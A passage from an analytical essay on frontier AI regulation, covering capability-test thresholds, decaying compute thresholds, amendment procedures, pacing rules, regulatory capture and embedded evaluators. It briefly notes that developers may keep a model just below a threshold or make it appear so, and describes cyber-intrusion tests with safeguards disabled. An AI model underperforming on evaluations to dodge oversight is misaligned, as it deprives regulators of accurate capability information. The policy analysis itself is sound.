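Detecting a change that large takes far fewer than 1,470 tasks. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, at 95% confidence. Dangerous abilities can therefore be easier to detect than small differences between rival models, if the abilities arrive in large steps and someone has built a suitable test.

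However, the apparent size of the step depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. That is a big improvement, but not a change from always failing to always succeeding. A legal threshold set at solving half of the hard challenges would not have covered GPT-6 Astra.

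The British result may overstate or understate what the models can do. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. But according to Thesis9, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, and the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that succeeds every time may be capable of much more. The network took five months to build and two models beat it the first time the institute used it, so it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

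Noise is also a problem when a model is close to the threshold. Suppose a duty applies to any model that breaks into the network on at least half of 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would trigger the duty about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would avoid it about one time in six. A regulator can choose which mistake to make more often. If a single success is enough, even a model with a true success rate of 10% will trigger the duty 72% of the time. That lower threshold seems better when the duty is extra security and the danger is an attacker who can keep trying.

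An absolute threshold can still disturb a close race. If one developer's model falls just above the threshold and a rival's falls just below, only the first developer has to do the extra work. Both also have a reason to keep a model slightly below the threshold, or to make it look as though it is. When OpenAI's models beat the British network, the institute had not yet tested any other developer's models on it, so nobody could say whether OpenAI's rivals had crossed the same threshold.

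The alternative is to require the same conduct from every developer near the frontier, whatever its latest model can do. Compute and revenue are good enough for identifying these developers, and there are only about ten, so defining the group broadly adds little burden. A regulator can check whether a company ran its tests, secured its weights and reported an incident on time without deciding whose model is better. The law could then reserve its most expensive requirements for models that reach a danger threshold.

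California's law partly takes this approach and shows how little a conduct rule can demand. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls it a "very light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but they choose their own danger thresholds and tests. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's heavier duties.

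Two developers could both comply even if one put ten times as much effort into safety as the other. To prevent that, the law would have to specify how thorough the tests must be and what safeguards a given result requires. The regulator would then still need reliable capability evaluations to judge whether each model's safeguards were adequate. It could leave customers and investors to judge which developer is ahead.

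## Keeping rules current while the frontier moves

A rule for frontier AI can fit the industry when it passes and be outdated a year later, and some parts of it become outdated faster than others. The group of companies that must comply changes slowly because few newcomers can afford to join it, but the numerical threshold that defines the group can become outdated much sooner. Tests quickly stop being useful, as the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network did the first time it was used. Required safeguards can fail as soon as someone publishes a way around them.

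Lawmakers can avoid naming particular safeguards, so that a law doesn't need amending when better ones appear. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the developer has adequate safeguards. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. But developers can't tell exactly what that wording requires until a regulator or a court interprets it, which can take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

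### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can easily change the course of a young technology but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many companies, workers and customers depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

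A government regulating frontier AI can know too little about new models and, at the same time, have too little leverage over released ones. Regulators in 2026 know a good deal about the models of 2024, but only part of that knowledge applies to the models now in training. They also lose some leverage with each release, and they lose the most when a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them.

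### The EU's timetable

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for models without a fixed purpose. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

| Date | Step | OpenAI's leading public model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
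| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | o3, then GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The Commission therefore got its enforcement powers more than five years after the proposal, and about 32 months after negotiators agreed on the rules for these models. By then, the duties to test models, report incidents and prevent theft still made sense, but the compute threshold was much more outdated.

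In July 2026, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products must comply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The duty to watermark AI-generated content moved to December 2026. None of these duties concerns how developers train frontier models, and the legal news site ComplexDiscovery reported that the enforcement date for the Commission's AI Office did not change.

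The European Parliament and Council give late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Companies were about to face legal duties before anyone had agreed on how to meet them. The Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. But the amending law mostly postponed or softened duties, and industry resists such changes less than it resists new duties.

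### How a fixed compute threshold decays

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Suppose the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, and an ability now takes k times the legal threshold. The ability slips under the threshold after t years, where

t = ln k ÷ ln g.

If efficiency triples each year, an ability that needs three times the threshold today will escape the rule in one year.

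| Compute needed today | g = 1.8 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the threshold | 1.9 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 10 times the threshold | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 times the threshold | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The outer columns roughly match the uncertainty in an older estimate for image-recognition models, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses as a starting point. That estimate is a factor of 2.5 a year, with an 80% interval of about 1.8 to 6. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. Tripling each year is a reasonable round number, but the paper's data end before developers began training models to reason at length, which may have changed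 the rate.

The frontier also moves in the other direction because developers keep using more compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. If it were meant to catch a fixed dangerous ability, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, so one threshold cannot serve both purposes. If it is left unchanged, it covers more and more ordinary models while missing increasingly capable ones.

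Thresholds set in dollars become outdated even faster, because chips also get cheaper. An older projection from CNAS, a Washington think tank, was that the cost of training a model to a given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year.

The price of using a model has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure measures what users pay to run a finished model, not the compute used to train it, so it doesn't belong in the formula above. With g = 13, an ability at ten times the threshold would seem to fall below it in 11 months, compared with 25 months if training efficiency triples each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, and attributed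 only about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms after accounting for competition and cheaper hardware.

The price of using a model matters for a different part of the law, the safeguards that rely on attacks being expensive. If breaking into a company's network takes $10,000 worth of model use today, a 13-fold annual fall in price would cut that to about $60 in two years. Such a safeguard would then fail even if no new model came out.

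### Faster ways to change a rule

Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure that fills in or updates specified details of a law. Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. They can reject the act but not amend it, which makes the procedure faster but removes most of the debate.

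Scheduled reviews give up much less but also achieve less. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, yet the EU needed a new law to add the ban on sexual images. California's annual reviews of its definitions end in recommendations that the legislature can ignore.

Expert committees can revise technical standards without going back to the legislature, though the EU's delays show that this isn't always fast. Relying on committees also moves decisions about how much safety is enough to unelected experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned.

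A law can also set a deadline for the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses an American framework in which a government centre must evaluate each frontier model before release. If the centre doesn't finish in time, the developer can release the model anyway. This protects developers from slow officials, but an understaffed centre would let models through unchecked.

### Tacit acceptance at sea

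Treaties are usually harder to change than laws. For example, an amendment to the 1960 convention on safety at sea took effect only after two thirds of the member countries had accepted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted six sets of amendments to the convention between 1966 and 1973, and none got enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

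The 1974 version of the convention, known as SOLAS, no longer requires governments to explicitly accept amendments to its technical parts. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of member governments, or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

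In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A rule requiring ferries to have indicators showing whether their doors are closed followed in April 1988 and took effect in October 1989, after the minimum of 18 months. Other amendments have taken longer. Those adopted in May 2016 and May 2018 both took effect in January 2020, after about 43 and 19 months respectively, according to dates listed by the legal database i-law.

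The IMO deliberately slowed its own rule changes when its *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) restored a four-year cycle for most of them. The guidance allows exceptions after a serious accident or near miss if similar incidents are likely to affect much of the world's fleet. An AI agreement could allow similar exceptions, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would have been an obvious candidate for one.

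Tacit acceptance weakens consent because it binds governments that do nothing. A dispute over shipping emissions shows how states respond when they care about that loss. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft carbon-pricing system for ships, meant to take effect by tacit acceptance in late 2027. At the October meeting called to adopt it, opponents proposed requiring each country's explicit acceptance instead. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that this would have left the starting date uncertain and perhaps prevented the system from ever taking effect. Members never voted on that proposal. They voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision on the system for a year, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

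In December 2026, states at the UN shipping talks again put off adopting climate regulations. They approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks, and measures can now start in 2029 at the earliest, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Tacit acceptance brings a rule into force sooner once states adopt it, but it can't make them adopt it. It may make them more cautious about doing so, since they will be bound if they stay silent afterwards.

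The procedure would help less in frontier AI than it does in shipping. In a treaty between only the United States and China, either country could block an amendment, because one objection is more than a third of the votes. The procedure would still prevent a legislature from holding up an agreed change by failing to vote on it. The parties could also choose a much shorter waiting period, since AI developers don't have to refit ships. Another model is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members can tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification.

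### Rules that limit speed

If rules can't keep up with the frontier, a government can try to slow the frontier down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four ways to do this. The AI Futures Project drafted them in less than a week and calls them tentative.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They can stockpile data for later training |
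| Minimum shares | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | The remainder grows along with the total |
| Older models only | AI may assist AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Each company may add at most a 1% existential risk per month | The estimates are subjective |

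None of these rules is tied to a specific level of capability, so they stay relevant as models improve. The minimum shares also avoid the problem of distinguishing safety research from capability research. A company must publish what it does with the 25%, so if it used that computing power for capability research, it would pay the full cost and give the results to its rivals.

But percentage limits also weaken over time. If a company cuts capability research from 50% to 5% of its computing power, and that total doubles every six months, the research will use as much computing power as it did before the cut in about 20 months. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages.

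The paper argues that a risk cap would be best if officials could run it well. Fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a cap would slow companies most when the danger is greatest. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A cap of 1% a month is also far more lenient than the standards in other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

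Gan examines whether a government could cap the monthly risk while also setting a deadline for each advance, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. Whether it could do both depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's example, companies at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The deadline allows 12 more months, for a total of 30. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes about 17. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the job takes 34 months, and no rule can ensure that companies meet both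 the deadline and the ceiling. Meeting both requires safety research to be at least 17/30, or about 57%, as productive as assumed.

That minimum leaves no computing power for development. Gan therefore also tests a plan in which a company spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its models in the original order and at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during the year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with Gan's assumed 75% at full speed, but customers get no service for 30 months.

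Simpler rules can increase the probability of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum computing shares raise it by about 5 percentage points and a limit to older models raises it by about 17, because companies spend longer running dangerous models without learning to control them. Gan also tried ten versions of how safety research might work, and the minimum shares reduced the probability in all of them, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. This favours starting with computing shares, which auditors can check, over a ceiling that requires someone to measure existential risk every month.

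These results depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses about speed and danger, and on the assumption that companies obey. A long pause also lets unused computing power pile up, so if one country broke the pause, the others would have less time to respond.

### Whether haste locks in mistakes

Fast procedures can also produce bad rules. Companies then spend money on compliance, and those that have adapted may resist changes to the rules. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but find other parts of the case for pacing less clear. They recommend steps that would be useful either way, such as working with China on guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and preparing ways to verify an agreement.

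The EU's experience supports part of the objection. By 2026, its lawmakers had concluded that the AI Act defined safety components too broadly and that its duty to train staff about AI didn't suit every company. But they corrected both mistakes within two years of the Act's entry into force.

Delay can lock in mistakes as well. Tom Pickerell warns in the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) that each year without a rule, shipowners order more vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades. AI developers likewise build data centres and publish model weights while legislators wait for better evidence.

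Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, the objection applies most strongly to rules that prescribe a particular technical method, and only weakly to duties to report incidents or admit inspectors, which a legislature can easily repeal. A pause that expires after a few months unless legislators renew it is also easier to undo than the release of a model's weights, though not if a foreign rival takes the lead in the meantime.

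## Regulatory capture

Rules that can change quickly give officials discretion, such as the European Commission when it adjusts a compute threshold, or a regulator who assesses risk every month. Companies have a strong interest in how officials use that discretion. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out new competitors can make a few established companies a lot of money while costing each customer very little, so the companies organize and lobby, and most customers never notice. One of Stigler's examples was occupational licensing, which lets people already in a trade limit how many others can join it.

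Scholars since Stigler have required more proof of capture than a company's approval of a rule, which his theory can make seem sufficient. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter says that anyone alleging capture must state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately helped to cause the change. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar test for AI. Its definition of capture excludes bad laws that companies had no part in and successful lobbying for good laws.

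People who disagree about the purpose of AI regulation will also disagree about whether companies have captured it. The experts in this study named 14 goals for regulation, although nearly every expert included preventing harm.

### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and think tanks, most of them American. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts named these channels of influence most often.

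| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Take part directly in making policy | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, for example by funding them | 10 |
| Information management | Control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

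The researchers showed each expert a list of possible channels, so the counts reflect which ones the experts recognized, not how well each one works. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy. The interviews also predate most of AI companies' election spending.

Control of information is an important route to regulatory capture in frontier AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognize their own ignorance ask the dominant companies for help, even though those companies have a stake in the answer. Companies can also send an agency more technical material than its staff can read.

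Evidence from other industries suggests that businesses can influence rules through submissions to regulators. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 US rules. Agencies tended to shift their final rules towards what businesses asked for, but not towards what other groups wanted.

Aviation regulators depend on industry expertise too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional committee concluded that this delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency.

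The movement of staff between companies and regulators, often called the revolving door, can contribute to capture, since an official who hopes for a job at a developer may go easy on it. But governments also get much of their expertise this way. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had earlier led OpenAI's language model alignment team. A ban on such hires would leave the regulator even more dependent on what companies tell it.

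### Whether licensing would shut out rivals

In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published plans for regulating frontier models within five weeks. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block model releases from the day it opened. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. It would begin with voluntary reviews, which might later become a condition of selling a model. Altman suggested an international forum led by the United States, which would certify companies and countries and could deny access to frontier models to those that didn't comply.

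Critics thought the case fit Stigler's theory. Axios noted that the three companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. R Street, a free-market think tank, has also warned that industry could shape AI safety rules to its own advantage.

The objection rests partly on the fact that a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, 2% for one at California's $500 million threshold, and 100% for a startup that earns $10 million. At the frontier, however, a newcomer needs billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so another $10 million a year would hardly affect its decision to enter. The cost would do more damage if the law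 also covered small companies that adapt existing models.

Licensing also threatens open-weight developers because a licence might require them to monitor how people use their models, or to withdraw a model that proves dangerous. They can do neither once they have published the weights, so such a condition amounts to a ban on open-weight models above the threshold. The ban could prevent the irreversible release of a dangerous model, and also protect the profits of companies that keep their weights secret. To prove capture, critics would have to show that the condition goes further than the danger justifies.

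A licensing system that shut out competitors might slow the race, although models of the race give conflicting results on whether having fewer firms makes it safer. Customers would probably pay higher prices either way, and they would have fewer alternatives if one of the remaining companies behaved badly.

Accusations of capture can serve commercial interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some of the companies and investors making them are sincere, because a developer that wants no regulation can present its lobbying as a defense of small competitors.

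### Whether money buys weak rules

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the opposite worry, that companies would get weak rules or none at all. They cited attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds. The same company can lobby in both directions. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license powerful models. But as the forum post *reverse regulatory capture* points out, OpenAI had lobbied in Europe to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's strictly regulated "high risk" category.

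In the United States, the AI industry now spends money on elections as well as lobbying. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It favors light national rules over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. Opponents of strict rules started with about five times as much money as this, but the contributions also show that the industry is divided over regulation.

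Wealthy industries don't always get the policies they want. Many technology companies wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the US House of Representatives passed one in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Invoking the race with China costs companies much less than campaign donations. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that deregulation can't secure a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The shrinking gap is a good reason to doubt that a few months of extra speed would bring permanent safety. Abiri also claims that good regulation often helps innovation, but this argument is weaker. Much of the research on it concerns environmental rules, and frontier developers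 compete over much shorter periods than car makers subject to such rules.

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice shows how hard it is to prove capture. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the work, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed, but model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that civil society groups had no comparable access and that the drafts had become weaker. Yet Meta refused to sign the final text that July, saying it went far beyond the AI Act. The developers clearly had privileged access, but it is harder to tell how much of the text they changed or whether each change harmed the public.

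The evidence for weak rules is stronger than the evidence for a licensing cartel. No major jurisdiction has adopted the kind of licensing critics fear, while California's legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. But legislators may also weaken a bill because they sincerely fear losing jobs or falling behind China.

Competition between governments strengthens AI companies' bargaining position. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a two-level contest in which states use AI, privacy and copyright rules to promote their own interests while companies try to influence those rules. A company can threaten to leave a jurisdiction with strict rules, as OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, briefly did with the EU in May 2023.

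Governments face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and compliance burdens. Differing rules invite arbitrage if companies can serve every market from the most lenient country. If each government instead enforces its own rules in its market, companies can't escape them so easily, but they have to comply with many sets of rules at once, which is hardest for small developers. Lancieri and colleagues expect some governments with similar interests to harmonize their rules in clubs, and others to move toward isolation because of strong national interests. A club would make it harder for companies to play one member off against another, but it would also let lobbyists focus on a single set of rules.

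### Regulators in China

A treaty would rely on each government to enforce it at home, and China's regulators have little independence from the government or the Communist Party. In the early 2000s, China set up a separate commission to regulate electricity, but control over prices stayed with the planning ministry. The government merged the commission into another agency in 2013.

When China's leadership wants action, however, regulators can overrule even a very powerful company. In November 2020 they halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them. A Chinese AI company would therefore find it hard to defy a treaty that the leadership wanted to enforce. The greater risk is that the leadership would lose interest or quietly exempt a project of its own. China has enforced its existing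 AI rules unevenly, in campaigns that follow political priorities.

Local officials may also protect a successful company from the central government, because they benefit from growth and investment. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A provincial government that regarded an AI developer as its local champion could likewise warn the company of inspections or help it write a reassuring safety report.

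A treaty clause requiring an independent regulator would therefore achieve little in China. A more useful clause would require records that foreign experts can check and inspectors who answer to the central government. China's civil nuclear industry is a partial precedent. Its regulators are part of the government, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also visit some plants. But China decides which civil plants to open to them, and an AI treaty with that weakness would miss any secret project.

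American regulators would face political pressure too. A president who feared losing the race could tell an agency to be lenient with American developers, so neither side could safely assume that the other's regulator was independent.

### Who evaluates the developers

A government that wants to rely less on companies' own reports needs people who can check them. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding and stricter ethics rules. Britain's AI Security Institute is an example of a public evaluator. Pay is an obstacle, because the ordinary US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year and frontier developers offer experienced researchers several times that. Congress lets some financial regulators set higher salaries, and it could do the same for an AI agency.

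In the meantime, outside evaluators have started working inside the companies by invitation. Two of them have disclosed the terms of their work: METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table's details on METR come from METR itself, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

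| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None, apart from computing power, equipment and workspace |
| Company's control over the report | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in set categories | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
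| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted evidence that mattered to the findings | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how its restrictions affected the findings |

Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its six-week pilot at OpenAI isn't comparable. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, but the complete report, including what is withheld from the public, goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

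OpenAI made agreements with three other evaluators, including METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

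NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two evaluators seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, a common remedy for the revolving door.

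The first results from Anthropic show what publication rights can achieve. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version of its report that it might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated from one of its main indicators that the speedup was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would not have heard of that disagreement without outside access.

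METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's judgment. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern in a close race, but it would also be a convenient excuse for hiding something embarrassing. Because Anthropic decides which information qualifies, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A regulator with its own right to see and publish evidence could settle such disputes.

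Evaluators' funding raises a further doubt about their independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. It plans to propose a system of government support by December 15. Nonprofit evaluators can also raise money from donors. METR, for example, secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

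*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It is also small, and its first assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks. Most importantly, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't remove its examiners. Even this protection doesn't always prevent capture. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by the finance professor David Beim found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating staff regularly might help, but it would sacrifice some of what they have learned about each company.

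### Whether capture is a reason not to regulate

Carpenter and his co-editor, David Moss, distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new regulator. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the regulation still does more good than harm. Aviation seems to be an example of weak capture, because flying is very safe despite the FAA's failures over the 737 MAX.

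In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, with the same capability gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5 as before, an expected penalty of 0.35 makes a floor of 0.9 sustainable. If lobbying halves that penalty, the highest sustainable floor falls to 0.55. The risk of disaster then rises from 10% to 45%, which is a large increase but still below the 80% risk without any rule. The law would be useless only if the regulator never punished anyone. In that case it could also do harm, for example by overriding stricter state laws or by convincing the public that somebody had checked the models.

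*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture as a reason to avoid a central regulator. It says that AI developers might capture one, but so might lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, which could press it to restrict systems that threaten their income. The paper instead proposes that private organizations, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get some protection from lawsuits.

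Several competing certifiers would be harder to capture than one agency, but developers might choose the most lenient. Credit-rating agencies had an incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for their ratings. A system of competing certifiers would therefore need a capable public overseer, which companies could also try to capture. Leaving developers unregulated wouldn't avoid the problem, since they would set their own standards.

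How regulation is designed matters more than whether to regulate at all. Exempting small companies reduces the danger that a law will protect the leaders, but lobbyists can then push to widen the exemption. Fixed rules leave less room for private influence than broad standards do, as *reverse regulatory capture* argues, but they become outdated sooner. A legislature could combine the two by requiring companies in law to run tests, admit inspectors and publish results, while letting the regulator update the tests as long as it gives its reasons publicly. A company could still lobby for an easier test, but its rivals and outside researchers would see the change and could object.

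## What national rules can do without a treaty

Even if a regulator resists company influence, its government may weaken the rules to attract AI developers or to keep its own developers from falling behind those in other countries. A large market's rules can counter this pressure, because a company that must follow them to sell there may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article.

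### What pushes national rules down or up

Companies move to escape rules only if moving is easy. A company can change its state of incorporation with some paperwork, but a frontier developer that left the United States would have to persuade its researchers to relocate, find enough electricity for its data centres, and get American permission to export its chips. Threats to leave are therefore less credible in frontier AI than in many industries.

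But a government may also weaken rules because it fears slowing down the companies that stay, and a close foreign rival is enough to cause that fear. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. The order he signed on June 2 asks developers to give the government early access to new models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the period for this voluntary review shrank from 90 days to 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licence.

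European governments have felt similar pressure. Chatham House reports that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Britain's government promised AI regulation but then focused on attracting American investment.

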